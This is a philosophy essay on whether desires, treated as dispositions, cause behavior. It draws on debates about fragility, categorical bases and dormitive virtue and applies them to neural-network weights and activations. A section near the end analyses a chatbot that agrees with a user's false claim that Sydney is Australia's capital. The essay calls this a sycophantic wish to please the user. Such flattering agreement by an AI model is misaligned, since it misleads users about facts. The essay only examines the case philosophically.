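# Do desires cause behavior if they are dispositions? Categorical bases and distributed desires in people and neural networks

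## Desires as dispositions, and why their causal role is in doubt

A desire explanation accounts for what someone did by what that person wanted, usually together with what the person believed. For example, "Nora put the kettle on because she wanted tea" explains her action by her desire and leaves unstated her belief that boiling water is a step toward tea. People often explain each other this way, and they now explain AI systems this way too when they write that a model did something because it wanted to. Most philosophers of action take the "because" to be causal, meaning that Nora's desire helped to bring about what she did. Many philosophers also think that a desire is a disposition, which is a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. These two views are hard to hold together because there are serious arguments that dispositions never cause anything.

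### The "because" in "because she wanted to"

Before the philosopher Donald Davidson published "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" in 1963, many of his contemporaries were convinced that reasons could not be causes. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, they would have denied that Gilbert's decision to propose to Gertrude caused him to kneel. They thought a reason explains an action by making sense of it, as when we learn the point of Gilbert's kneeling and see how it fits his plans and the customs around him.

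Davidson (reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events*, 2001) agreed that reasons make sense of actions. He analyzed a reason as a favorable attitude toward actions of some kind, together with a belief that the action is of that kind. A reason explains an action only under some descriptions. Suppose a man flips a switch because he wants the light on, and unknowingly alerts a prowler. For Davidson, "flipping the switch" and "alerting the prowler" describe the same action, but the man's desire for light explains it only under the first description.

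A non-causal account can provide all of that, but it leaves out the difference between doing something for a reason and merely having that reason while doing it. A man who exercises may want to lose weight and think exercise will help, yet go to the gym only because his friends are there. Davidson proposed that causation makes the difference. In another of his examples, a poisoner wants to spare Charles pain and also wants him out of the way, and may be wrong about which motive led to the poisoning. The poisoner can be wrong only if there is a fact about which motive it was. How well the motives fit the deed cannot determine that fact, because both fit it.

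This argument is strong, but it is not a proof. Davidson called his account the best available only "failing a satisfactory alternative". Capraru, in *Why are people often rational?*, thinks that several opponents of the causal view, including Ginet, Wilson and Sehon, have found such an alternative, and so defends the view on other grounds. People often do what they have reason to do, which is easy to explain if reasons cause actions but otherwise looks like an enormous coincidence.

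### Wanting as being disposed to act

The dispositional theory of desire starts from the idea that someone who wants a thing tends to try to get it, though people do nothing about many of the things they want. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Desire* (2009), Janet craves a mango but has none in the house and is not willing to go shopping. She still wants one, since she would get one if it were less trouble.

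On the simplest version of the theory, to want something is just to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. This counts too many dispositions as desires. A woman who stutters is disposed to act so as to stutter, but she does not want to. The usual revision says that to want something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. This also has counterexamples, such as a nervous tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will cause a double fault and may find herself serving that way without wanting the fault. Some philosophers respond that a desire is a state whose function is to produce the action, and that the player's belief has no such function.

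According to a well-known formulation by the philosopher Robert Stalnaker (1984), a person who desires that P has a disposition to do things that would tend to make P the case if that person's beliefs were true. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025), a paper on whether things can go well or badly for AI systems, quotes this formulation. The condition about beliefs allows for mistakes. Suppose Nora reaches for the blue tin because she believes it holds tea, when it actually holds coffee. Opening the tin won't get her tea, but it would if her belief were true, so her reaching for it still counts as a sign that she wants tea.

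On Stalnaker's matching definition of belief, someone who believes that P is disposed to do what would get them what they want if P and their other beliefs were true. Each definition mentions the other state, so nobody can apply either one alone. When Nora reaches for the blue tin, she could equally well want tea and be wrong about what's in the tin, or want coffee and be right. To tell which, an observer needs to see much more of her behavior and work out her beliefs and desires together.

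This theory does not require any particular internal structure. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that it therefore allows quite simple artificial systems to have beliefs and desires, provided that they act in the right patterns. I think the lack of a structural requirement also raises the doubt about whether desires cause behavior.

 The definition is about what an agent would do, and is silent on what inside the agent does the producing.

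The theory is popular enough that Timothy Schroeder, one of its opponents, calls it the "standard theory". Rival theories tie desire to feeling (being disposed to take pleasure in its seeming that P) or to reward (using representations of P to drive reward-based learning). Davidson did not accept the dispositional theory either, because he thought desires also show themselves in feelings and in actions that they give no reason for. But his causal claim is now usually combined with the dispositional theory. Alvarez writes in *Desires, Dispositions and the Explanation of Action* that the most common answer today is that desires are dispositional states and explain actions causally, as dispositions in general explain what they give rise to.

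### What a disposition is, and what lies under it

The standard example of a disposition is the fragility of a glass. When someone strikes the glass and it shatters, the blow is the stimulus, which triggers the disposition, and the shattering is the manifestation, the response that displays it. A glass can be fragile even if nobody ever strikes it.

The glass is fragile because of its structure, such as the bonds between its molecules, and this structure is the categorical basis of its fragility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Dispositions* (2006) gives a definition by Prior, Pargetter and Jackson, on which the basis is the property that, together with the stimulus, is causally sufficient for the manifestation. In *The Material Mind*, Kistler explains the contrast between "categorical" and "dispositional" by how we describe the two kinds of property. When we call a vase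 fragile, we say what would happen if it fell, but when we call a ball spherical, we say only how it is, with every point on its surface the same distance from the center.

A property is causally efficacious if it produces an effect. Causal relevance is weaker: a relevant property matters to whether the effect occurs, even if it doesn't produce it. If the glass has a blue tint, the tint is neither efficacious nor relevant, since a clear glass of the same make would also have broken. The molecular bonds are both. Fragility at least seems relevant, because a glass that wasn't fragile would have survived the blow. Whether fragility is also efficacious is disputed. According to the impotence thesis, it is not, because the bonds fully produce the breaking. Writers do not always distinguish the two notions. Jennifer McKitrick, for example, uses "relevance" for what others call efficacy.

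### Weights and activations

The obvious candidate for a categorical basis in a neural network is its weights. A network consists of many simple units that pass numbers to one another. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, and passes on a number that depends on the sum. For example, a unit might have two inputs, with weights 2 and −1, and pass on the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. If the inputs are 3 and 1, the sum is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5, and the unit passes on 5. If the inputs are 1 and 4, the sum is −2, and the unit passes on 0. The 5 and the 0 are activations, which changed with the input while the weights stayed the same.

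A large language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, has billions of weights. Training adjusts them in small steps until the outputs score better on some measure. After that, developers normally leave the weights alone, and the network computes new activations for each text it processes.

Philosophers distinguish between standing and occurrent desires. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ben wants a new pair of skates for two or three months, but the desire is at the back of his mind most of that time. It is a standing desire while it has no effect on him, and an occurrent one when it affects what he thinks, feels or does. If a network has standing desires, they would have to rest on the weights, because the weights persist after the activations are gone. Given a suitable input, the desire would manifest in the activations and, through them, in the output.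 The input therefore corresponds to the blow, the output to the shattering, and the weights to the molecular bonds. The activations are more like the cracks spreading through the glass.

A system can also store a goal outside the network, as written text that a program feeds back in. The basis of the desire then includes both the text and the weights that determine what the network does with it. The same weights usually serve many ends at once, so there may be no particular group of them that we could identify as the desire.

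Some philosophers would object that only occurrent desires are real desires, and that a standing desire is just a disposition to generate them. On that view, the weights contain no desires, and we should look for them in the activations instead. But standing desires seem to explain some things in their own right. For example, when a new tin of tea in her boyfriend's kitchen catches Nora's eye, the natural explanation is that she already wanted to know what teas were available to her.

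The weights are also "categorical" only relative to behavior, as the structure underlying the outputs. We describe a weight of 2 with an "if" too: if the sending unit passes on some number, the receiving unit gets twice that number. In a running machine, electric charges in memory and the circuits that do the multiplying make this true. Relative to the hardware, then, a weight looks a lot like a disposition with a basis of its own. The usual definitions allow this because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, they leave open whether the basis of a disposition may itself be dispositional. Some philosophers argue that properties such as electric charge are dispositions with nothing further underneath. Anyone who denies that a desire causes behavior on the ground that the weights cause it needs a reason for not denying the same of the weights.

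### Ryle's argument and the reply from standing conditions

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave an older argument against dispositions as causes, which doesn't depend on their bases. He thought that motives were dispositions and that causes had to be events. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he wrote that "Motives are not happenings", and so they are the wrong type of thing to be causes. Suppose a man passes his neighbor the salt out of politeness. He was polite before dinner and will be polite after it, so his politeness cannot explain why he passes the salt at that moment, but hearing his neighbor ask for it can. Similarly, a glass may be brittle all day, but the stone that hits it at 10 p.m. explains why it breaks then.

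Ryle thought that dispositional explanations were informative. He compared statements about dispositions to tickets that entitle the holder to make inferences. If you know that John Doe knows French, you are entitled to expect that he will understand a telegram in French. But Ryle said that such statements "narrate no incidents", and he thought it was a mistake to look for a hidden incident that they report.

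One reply goes back to John Stuart Mill, who argued in 1843 that the last condition to be met, which sets off the effect, is no more closely related to the effect than the other conditions are. Kistler illustrates this with a copper wire. A change in the voltage across the wire changes the current, but a constant voltage, together with the wire's resistance, also determines how much current flows. For example, 12 volts across 6 ohms gives 2 amperes for as long as both stay the same. Voltage and resistance are causes even though they are lasting conditions. We tend to reserve the word "cause" for changes because changes are what we notice.

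Davidson made a similar reply in 1963, pointing out that people say a bridge collapsed because of a structural defect, or a plate broke because it had a crack. He added that naming such a condition gives a cause only if we assume that some event came first. With actions, that event is often easy to find. For example, a driver who signals a turn has just noticed the turn coming up. Kistler also concedes that static properties might be unable to cause a change by themselves.

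As an answer to the point about timing, this seems to me to be enough.

 

The salt example shows that politeness is not the whole cause, but nobody needs to claim that it is. Ryle had a second reason to deny that dispositions are causes, which concerns what a disposition is. Alvarez (2015), in *Ryle on Motives and Dispositions*, argues that Ryle and Davidson were closer than they look, since both thought that some event triggers an action and explains why it happened when it did. Their real disagreement was over dispositions. Davidson thought a disposition could be a state of the person, and so a causal condition of the action. Ryle thought that having a disposition is being liable to do certain things if certain conditions arise, and that this is not a state of the person.

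The copper wire example does not answer this second reason, because Ryle could accept that steady states are causes and still deny that dispositions are states. Kistler answers it separately, arguing that the conditional way we describe dispositions misleads us. Only the manifestation exists conditionally. The vase may never break, but it is fragile now, and that fragility may contribute to its breaking later.

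Even if that is right, the wire leaves a harder question open. Resistance looks like a disposition too, since it concerns how much current would flow at a given voltage, and the wire has the resistance it has because of the structure of the copper. Does the resistance do the work, or does the structure? One can ask the same about a desire and the brain, or a desire and the weights of a network. These are the main answers:

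- Dispositions are causally impotent, and desires are no exception.
- A desire is identical with its basis, so it causes whatever the basis causes.
- A desire is distinct from its basis and is a cause in its own right.
- A desire explains an action without causing it.
- A desire explains why a system is built to respond to a given trigger in one way and not another.

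## Whether fragility or molecular structure breaks the glass

A wire's resistance depends on the structure of the copper, and a glass's fragility depends on its molecular bonds. In *Three theses about dispositions*, Prior, Pargetter and Jackson (1982) argued that every disposition has a causal basis and is distinct from that basis. From these two claims they derived the impotence thesis, which holds that the basis alone causes the effects we attribute to the disposition, such as the glass breaking. If they are right and desires are dispositions, Nora's desire for tea did not cause her to put the kettle on.

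### The argument for impotence

With an assumption that they acknowledged making, the argument is:

1. Every disposition has a causal basis.
2. The disposition and its basis are distinct properties.
3. The basis, together with the stimulus, is an operative sufficient condition for the manifestation.
4. No event has two operative sufficient conditions.
5. So the disposition does nothing to bring about the manifestation.

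A condition is sufficient for an effect if, given the laws of nature, the effect has to follow. Fragility meets this standard about as well as the bonds do, since a fragile glass breaks when someone strikes it in ordinary circumstances. The dispute is therefore over whether fragility is "operative", that is, whether it plays a part in the breaking. Suppose weak bonds also made glass cloudy, and nothing else did. Every cloudy glass would then break under a blow, but its cloudiness would play no part in the breaking. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Prior and colleagues think that fragility is likewise sufficient without contributing to the effect. Once the bonds have accounted for the breaking, there is "nothing left for any other properties of the object to do". This objection differs from the older one that "it broke because it was fragile" is an empty explanation, and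 it closely resembles Jaegwon Kim's later exclusion argument about the mind.

To show that every disposition has a basis, Prior and colleagues imagine someone knocking an object in a deterministic world, where earlier conditions determine everything that happens. If those conditions determine that the object won't break, it isn't fragile. If they determine that it will break, then something sufficient for the breaking caused it, and the part of that cause that lies in the object is the basis. Petersson (1999) uses the causal thesis against Ryle, who denied that dispositions, including desires, are inner states. Petersson argues that someone who calls a vase fragile does claim to know something about its inner nature.

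Electric charge may be an exception, but this matters little for glasses, brains or neural networks, which all have plenty of structure.

The weak bonds that form the basis of a glass's fragility are sufficient, together with a blow, to break it only if nothing interferes. A glass packed in thick foam keeps its weak bonds and may survive the blow. But it also stays fragile, so the example doesn't give fragility any advantage over the bonds.

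### Why fragility might not be the structure

A pane of glass and an old shellac record are both fragile. In the thesis *Dispositions*, Bucknell (2015) illustrates the argument from multiple realization by supposing that the glass is fragile because of molecular bonding α and the record because of crystalline structure β. If fragility were identical with both α and β, then α would be identical with β. They are different structures, so fragility cannot be identical with both.

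Prior and colleagues had another argument, which would work even if all fragile things had the same structure. It uses the philosopher Saul Kripke's term "rigid designator", which means a term that picks out the same thing in every possible situation in which that thing exists. "Benjamin Franklin" is rigid, but "the inventor of bifocals" is not, because someone else might have invented them. If two rigid terms pick out the same thing, they do so in every possible situation. Prior and colleagues took "fragility" and "having α" to be rigid. But fragile things might have lacked α, in which case fragility and having α would be different properties, so they are in fact different properties.

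Kripke had warned that a situation can seem possible when it isn't. For example, it seems that heat could have been something other than molecular motion. He argued that when we try to imagine this, we really imagine something else causing the sensation of heat. According to Prior and colleagues, we can't make this mistake about fragility. The sensation of heat is only a sign of heat, but the tendency to break when dropped is what we mean by fragility, so anything that has the tendency is fragile.

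Bucknell objects that this definition is false. A glass figurine packed in foam and a double box is fragile but would not break if someone dropped it. Prior and colleagues had themselves described a cup of toughened glass that a demon intends to shatter with lightning if anyone knocks it over. The cup would break, but it isn't fragile. They responded that "there are ways of breaking and ways of breaking", and that lightning is the wrong way. Bucknell thinks this response concedes the point, because if something can show the signs of fragility without being fragile, then fragility is like heat after all.

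The objection does not go far enough to save the identity. Bucknell would have to show that every imaginable fragile thing without α merely seems fragile. The demon's cup does merely seem fragile, but a shellac record with no demon nearby is fragile, since it breaks because of its own properties. A better definition of fragility would presumably still concern how things break, and things with different structures could still meet it.

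Prior and Jackson later identified fragility with a second-order property rather than any particular structure. On their view, to be fragile is to have some property or other that causes breaking in response to a blow. Suppose one employee has a key to the office and another has a card. Both have something that opens the door, but on any given morning it is the key or the card that opens it. Likewise, the glass and the record share the second-order property, but α causes the glass to break and β causes the record to break.

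On this view, we should expect dispositions to be causally impotent. Critics including Mumford, Heil and Martin consider that a reason to reject the view, since fragility does not seem causally superfluous. The question is still open. Friend and Kimpton-Nye, in *Dispositions and Powers* (2023), note that identifying dispositions with their bases would give them a causal role without duplicating causes, but they sympathize with the argument from multiple realization against doing so.

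### Identifying fragility with its basis

David Armstrong argued that fragility is identical to the glass's microstructure. He defined fragility as whatever property plays a certain causal role, and scientists have found that a certain microstructure plays it. He compared this to the discovery that genes are sections of DNA. If he is right, fragility does cause the glass to break, and it is not a second cause alongside the microstructure.

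Armstrong called the identity contingent: if some other property had played the role, fragility would have been that property. This treats "fragility" rather like "the inventor of bifocals", so the argument from rigid designation works against him only if there is good reason to think the word is rigid. Prior argued in 1985 that without rigid terms for properties we could not identify individuals across possible situations. Bucknell, following Kripke, answers that we stipulate whom we are talking about. For example, we can ask how Nora's morning would have gone if she had hated tea, and we don't first need to identify her by her love of it.

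The shellac record is a harder case for Armstrong because it actually exists. Heil replies that "fragile" is an imprecise word for a range of similar properties, and that the glass has one and the record has another. Kim made a related point with jade, which turned out to be two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. He argued that a property with many different bases has no more unity than the bases do.

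A drawback of this reply is that the glass and the record no longer share a property of fragility. That may be tolerable for glasses, but it is more awkward for desires, because we often explain why two people did the same thing by saying that they wanted the same thing, and we don't expect their brains to match. Mellor (2000), in *The Semantics and Ontology of Dispositions*, goes further than Heil and concludes that fragility is not a real property, although temperature is. What counts as fragile varies with the kind of thing and the kind of stress. A prefabricated bridge might break if dropped on the way to the site but easily withstand traffic.

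Heil and C. B. Martin also have a more general reason for denying that there are two properties. In their view, every property is both dispositional and qualitative. A ball's roundness is a quality we can see, and it also disposes the ball to roll. We can attend to either aspect, but nothing in the ball corresponds to the division. Kistler complains that this restates the problem, which was to understand how one property could be both. The view also doesn't settle what the glass and the record have in common, so Heil still needs the point about the imprecise word.

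### Identifying one instance at a time

Stephen Mumford tried to keep the identity while still treating fragility as something that glasses and records share. An instance of a property is one particular thing's having it. Mumford proposed that this glass's fragility is identical with its having α, and that this record's fragility is identical with its having β. It doesn't follow that α is β. If instances of properties are causes, this glass's fragility can cause it to break.

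Prior had already objected that if one thing can be an instance of two different properties, it is unclear what an instance is. She could also apply the argument from rigid designation to the identity of instances, since Kripke had used his original argument against both kinds of identity in the philosophy of mind. Mumford disagreed, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he gave little explanation.

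In a 2005 paper that Bucknell examines in detail, Bradley Rives argued that even a single instance of fragility can change its basis. He claimed that if some of the atoms in a vase were replaced with exactly similar ones, the vase would keep the same instance of fragility but have a new instance of molecular bonding. If so, the instance of fragility was never identical to the original instance of bonding.

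Bucknell points out that the survival of the vase doesn't prove the survival of its fragility, because a vase can lose some of its properties and remain the same vase. Perhaps it lost one instance of fragility and gained another just like it. Rives also argued that the fragility is the same because its causal role is the same. This is hard to reconcile with his own acceptance of the impotence thesis, on which fragility has no causal role. Besides, the vase behaves the same way before and after the replacement, so if having the same role is enough to make a property the same, the bonding is the same too.

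Paterson (2021), in *Dispositions and Token Identity*, gives a better case of the problem raised by the glass and the record, with only one object and no change over time. A vial contains two poisons, each of which is enough to kill, so its poisonousness has two complete bases at once. If we identify this instance of poisonousness with the presence of one poison, we have equal reason to identify it with the presence of the other. The presence of the first poison would then be identical with the presence of the second.

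Paterson uses two drinkers to argue that the poisonousness is not the presence of both poisons together. Jones is immune to the first poison and dies of the second, while Smith is immune to the second and dies of the first. If the poisonousness were both poisons together, and it killed Jones, then both would have contributed to his death, but the first had no effect on him. It doesn't help much to say instead that the poisonousness is the presence of one poison or the other. A particular poison causes each death, and the either-or property seems to play no more of a causal role than fragility did.

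A defender of instance identity could instead distinguish two kinds of poisonousness in the vial. Paterson doesn't rule this out, but he argues that anyone willing to do it could have distinguished glass-fragility from shellac-fragility at the start, as Heil does, without retreating to instances. He objects to that retreat and leaves open whether other grounds support identifying dispositions with their bases. For example, philosophers who think that all properties are particular to their bearers have an independent reason to talk about instances.

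### Two sufficient conditions for one event

The other way to resist the argument is to accept that fragility and the bonds are distinct but hold that both cause the breaking. This means denying that an event can have only one operative sufficient condition. Jonathan Schaffer argued in 2003 that events routinely have more than one. When a big round rock breaks a window, each half of the rock would have been enough, and the presence of one half doesn't stop the other from being a cause.

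Schaffer's example is good evidence against the general rule but weaker evidence that fragility causes anything. Each half of the rock hits the window and could have broken it without the other, whereas fragility adds no force of its own to whatever the bonds contribute. Without the rule, Prior and colleagues can no longer deduce that fragility causes nothing, but anyone who thinks it does cause something still has to explain how.

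Kistler draws a more relevant distinction, between independent causes and properties connected by law. Two properties can each be sufficient for an effect without being independent, if the laws of nature ensure that a thing with one also has the other. These laws make a glass with the relevant molecular bonds fragile, so the two properties don't occur together by coincidence. It would be incredible if every breaking had two independent causes that always happened to occur together.

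Rives tried to argue for the impotence thesis without the disputed rule. In his version, as Bucknell sets it out, the causal powers that go with a disposition are only some of those that go with its basis. So once we have listed what the glass's bonds enable it to do, we have listed everything it can do. By Occam's razor, we shouldn't posit more causally efficacious properties than we need, so we should conclude that fragility isn't one.

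This conclusion doesn't follow either. A shop that has recorded the day's takings should not add the morning's takings on top, because that would count the same money twice, but the morning's takings could still have paid a bill. Similarly, if the powers of fragility are among the powers of the bonds, it seems that fragility can still have those powers, as long as we don't add the two together. Rives allowed that in some circumstances we might credit a disposition with causal powers, which Bucknell finds a strange concession from a defender of the impotence thesis.

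All these arguments also presuppose some account of what makes a property causally relevant. Jennifer McKitrick reviewed several such accounts in 2005 and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, found that the most plausible ones give no clear reason to think dispositions are causally irrelevant to their manifestations.

### A cause that belongs to the whole glass

Armstrong and his opponents agree that whatever breaks the glass is microscopic, and disagree only about whether it is identical to fragility. Kistler thinks both sides confuse two senses of "basis", the property of an object that causes the manifestation and the set of properties of its parts that explain why it has that property. The cause may be a property of the whole object.

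He illustrates this with Armstrong's own example of genes. A section of DNA cannot pass on an organism's traits by itself, because it is only one part of a complex mechanism. The organism has the mechanism, so the capacity to pass on traits belongs to the organism.

Color vision provides a psychological example. In 1962 the psychologist Roger Shepard showed how to work out the arrangement of people's color representations from their judgments of similarity. The colors fit on a circle rather than a line, because people find red and violet, the two ends of the rainbow, more similar to each other than either is to green. A psychologist can use this circle to explain someone's judgments without knowing which neurons underlie it. Kistler thinks that the property that explains the judgments belongs to the person, whatever researchers later discover about the neurons.

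He also thinks that "dispositional" and "categorical" classify our words and concepts, not the properties themselves. A vase made of fine clay would break if it fell, just as a fragile one would, but we know this from laws people had to discover, not from the meaning of "clay". We can describe a single property in both ways. The definition of "fragile" may well mention having some property that plays a role, but it doesn't follow that the word names an extra, second-order property.

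Kistler can thus say that fragility is distinct from the molecular bonds and still a cause of the breaking. The bonds are sufficient for the breaking too, but he argues that this is no coincidence, because the bonds determine the property of the whole glass by law. If depending on something smaller kept a property from being a cause, the bonds would not be causes either, since they also depend on something smaller.

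This seems the most promising defense of dispositions as causes, although it shows only that fragility could have such a basis. The glass and the record would need to share some property of the whole object, perhaps one that governs how easily a crack spreads. Materials scientists would have to determine whether they do. If they don't, Heil's suggestion that "fragile" covers several properties becomes more attractive.

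### The same argument about wanting to please the user

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the chatbot agrees. When other users simply ask for the capital, it answers Canberra. One explanation of the first reply is that the model wanted to please the user. If this want is a disposition, the argument that fragility does not cause a glass to break seems to apply to it too. The want has a basis in the model's weights but is distinct from them, and the weights and the input are together sufficient for the reply, which leaves no causal role for the want.

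The claim that there is a basis also applies to chatbots, with a small change. Chatbots usually choose each word partly at random, using probabilities that the network computes. If the weights and the input give agreement a probability of 0.7, they are sufficient for that probability but not for the agreement itself. The 1982 definition of a causal basis explicitly allows for this. The conclusion then becomes that the want contributes nothing to the probability being 0.7.

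With that change, the basis is more clearly sufficient here than it is for the glass. Anyone with the weights, the input and the program can calculate the probabilities. We have to rule out foam around a glass separately, but much of what might interfere in a language model, such as an instruction to be blunt, is already part of the input.

Different weights could probably also give rise to the same disposition. Suppose one unit in a tiny network multiplies the input by 2 and another multiplies it by 3. An output unit multiplies the first result by 5 and the second by 1, then adds them. For an input of 4, the output is 5 × 8 + 1 × 12 = 52. If the two units swap their incoming and outgoing weights, the sum becomes 1 × 12 + 5 × 8, which is still 52, and the output is also unchanged for every other input. An identity theorist could say that this merely relabels the units. But that reply would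 not apply to two models of different sizes from different companies, both of which might be disposed to please their users.

Neural networks also raise a difficulty that the glass and the record do not, because the same weights underlie everything a model is disposed to do. If wanting to please and the ability to write French were both identical with the whole setting of the weights, they would be identical with each other. This is a problem for Mumford as well as Armstrong, since it arises within a single model. They could instead identify the desire with some narrower feature of the weights. But if the relevant weights all contribute to other dispositions too, the only feature that fits may be having weights that make the model please users, which is the second-order property again.

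One group of weights might make a model agree with mistaken claims, while another makes it praise bad poems. Disabling either group would leave the other tendency in place. If both tendencies manifest a single desire to please, that desire has different bases on different occasions, just as Paterson's vial killed Jones and Smith with different poisons.

The argument from rigid designation needs much more support for desire than for fragility. It relied on the claim that breaking under the right conditions defines fragility, which most people would accept in some form. For desire, it needs the claim that acting in the right ways defines wanting, which is the dispositional theory of desire itself. Someone who thinks that wanting requires pleasure or reward-based learning would say that a model could behave exactly as if it wanted to please without wanting anything.

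The rule against two operative sufficient conditions is no stronger for a network than for a glass, and Kistler's reply to it is, if anything, more convincing for a network. The weights and the program together fix the probability of every reply to every input. On the dispositional theory, those probabilities settle what the model wants, provided they also settle what it believes, so there is no coincidence between the weights and the want to explain.

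The claim that most needs support is that the chatbot has the disposition at all, which nobody has to defend for the glass. The chatbot's reply about Sydney could have come from a habit of continuing conversations agreeably, without any tendency to do whatever it takes to please. Kistler's discussion of electric charge suggests what evidence would help. A charged particle responds to electric fields, attracts opposite charges and swerves in magnetic fields. Nothing has one of these dispositions without the others, which is a reason to think a single property underlies them. If a model's flattery, its agreement with errors and its silence about a user's mistakes came and went together, there would be some reason to credit it with one want that causes all three. If they could easily be separated, "wants to please the user" would be more like Mellor's "fragile", a useful phrase with no single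 property underlying it.

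## Whether a sleeping pill works because it is sleep-inducing

At the end of Molière's comedy *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), the examiners ask a candidate doctor why opium puts people to sleep. He answers that it has a "dormitive virtue", a power to cause sleep, and they are delighted. The joke is that his answer only repeats the question. Some philosophers have drawn a further conclusion, which is that the power to cause sleep cannot be among the causes of anyone's sleep. Their argument is:

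1. Part of what "dormitive" means is that dormitive things put people to sleep.
2. So the connection between dormitivity and sleep is necessary.
3. The connection between a cause and its effect is contingent, because the cause would not have had that effect if the laws of nature had been different.
4. So dormitivity does not cause sleep.

The same argument would apply to fragility. It would also apply to Nora's desire for tea if wanting tea is defined as being disposed to do what will get her tea.

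McKitrick (1999), in *The Metaphysics of Dispositions*, calls this the "Analyticity Argument" and distinguishes it from the "No Work" argument, which claims that a disposition causes nothing because its basis already causes the effect. Suppose opium's power to cause sleep were a basic fact about it, with no underlying chemistry. No basis would then make that power redundant as a cause, so the No Work argument would not apply. But "dormitive" would still mean "sleep-inducing", so the Analyticity Argument would.

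### A property defined by its effects

The philosopher Ned Block connected Molière's joke to the mind in *Can the mind change the world?* (1990). He was concerned with second-order properties, and Prior and Jackson took fragility to be one. On this view, a pill is dormitive if it has some property or other that causes sleep. As McKitrick reports his argument, Block grants that dormitivity is sufficient for sleep but thinks the definition already explains why. He asks what reason we have to suppose that a law of nature also connects dormitivity and sleep.

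Many philosophers define mental states in the same way. Block illustrates this with a machine that sells Coke for ten cents and takes only nickels and dimes. In its first state, a dime gets you a Coke, while a nickel gets you nothing and moves the machine into its second state. In the second state, a nickel gets you a Coke, a dime gets you a Coke and a nickel in change, and either coin moves the machine back to the first. Being in the second state means having some property that makes the machine respond this way, whether the machine is made of gears or wooden levers. If pain and desire are more complicated states of this kind, Block's question about dormitivity applies to them too.

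Block conceded that a second-order property can have effects when someone recognizes it. A nurse who knows that a pill is sleep-inducing, but nothing about its chemistry, may lock it away from a patient who has to drive. A patient who hears what the pill does could even relax and fall asleep before it dissolves. Similarly, Nora's desire for tea would have an effect through being recognized if she noticed it and mentioned it to a friend. But usually she puts the kettle on without first noticing the desire, and Block's concession does not cover that case.

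### Opium and coffee

Kistler objects to the first two steps of the argument. If caffeine is an antidote to opium, someone who takes both may stay awake, even though the opium keeps its power and still produces a tendency to fall asleep. Philosophers call something an antidote or a mask if it stops a disposition from showing itself without removing it. Packing foam, for example, keeps a fragile glass from breaking, but the glass is still fragile. So the meaning of "dormitive" guarantees only that people who take opium fall asleep in ordinary circumstances.

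It follows that only some explanations that cite a dormitive virtue are true by meaning alone. "Opium puts people to sleep because it has a dormitive virtue" is one, but "Henri fell asleep at ten because the opium he smoked had a dormitive virtue" could be false, since Henri might have drunk coffee and stayed awake, or fallen asleep from exhaustion before the drug took effect. Kistler makes the same point about a toothache. The philosopher Carl Hempel proposed that "Paul has a toothache" means that Paul weeps, makes certain gestures, and says he has a toothache when someone asks. But Paul could do all this because he is a good actor, or he could have a toothache and hide it. So the meaning of "toothache" doesn't rule out that the toothache causes the weeping.

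However, the guarantee returns if we describe the circumstances more fully. If Henri took something that causes sleep in ordinary circumstances, and his circumstances were ordinary, then he slept, and we need no law of nature to conclude this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Choi and Gundersen would build the circumstances into the disposition. They think a glass in packing material is disposed to break when struck without the packing, but not simply when struck. The usual objection is that a glass's dispositions should depend on the glass alone, and the packing doesn't change the glass. Even if that is right, McKitrick points out that a clause like "other things being equal" doesn't help much here, because we might need one even where a law of nature is clearly involved.

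Her own reply, which doesn't need antidotes, is that a necessary connection between two descriptions doesn't settle whether the things they describe are cause and effect. "The cause of the fire caused the fire" cannot be false, but nobody would conclude that the cause of the fire didn't cause it. Similarly, sunburn is by definition a burn from the sun, and the sun still causes it. This reply seems decisive against the argument as Molière's joke suggests it.

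Frank Jackson, one of the three philosophers behind the impotence thesis, tried to restate the argument so that it no longer depended on words. An injection counts as lethal only if it kills someone, but the substance in the syringe would have been harmless under different laws of nature, so the causal connection is still contingent. Jackson thought fragility was different because, under any laws of nature, anything fragile would break if dropped. If fragility caused breaking, it would have that causal power necessarily, and he took David Hume to have shown that no property has its causal powers necessarily.

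McKitrick answers that this doesn't follow from the definition. Every fragile thing has some property that causes breaking, but the definition doesn't specify which. Fragility could be that property in one glass and not in another. This is logically correct, though it would be odd to defend fragility as a cause by saying that it only sometimes is one. Her other answer is more persuasive. Negatively charged particles repel each other, and it is far from obvious that something could be negatively charged without being disposed to do this. Some philosophers think that all properties are like charge in this respect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they conclude that Coulomb's law, which describes the forces between charges, could not have been different. That view is controversial, but Jackson needs it to be false and gives no argument against it.

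### Six tests of causal relevance

McKitrick (2005), in *Are Dispositions Causally Relevant?*, concludes that dispositions are causally relevant after comparing six proposed tests of causal relevance: explanatory power, counterfactual dependence, lawfulness, exclusion, independence and minimal sufficiency. She prefers some of these to others for reasons independent of dispositions, and her earlier thesis shows how the tests apply.

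A property has explanatory power if we can mention it in a causal explanation of the effect. Even Jackson agrees that dispositions have this power. Saying that a glass broke because it was fragile tells us that the breaking was due to the glass and not to something peculiar about the blow. But a property can have explanatory power without causing the effect. Suppose Johnny owns a white baseball and a yellow foam ball, and someone explains a broken window by saying that he threw the white one. This is a good explanation for someone who knows about both balls, even though the ball's whiteness didn't cause the window to break.

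Counterfactual dependence means that the effect would not have happened without the property. A tablet that wasn't soluble would not have dissolved, so solubility passes this test. The test is also too lenient. In an example of Block's, a metal rod heats up and sets off a bomb. The rod's electrical conductivity increases whenever its thermal conductivity does. The bomb would not have gone off if the electrical conductivity had not increased, but the conduction of heat caused the explosion.

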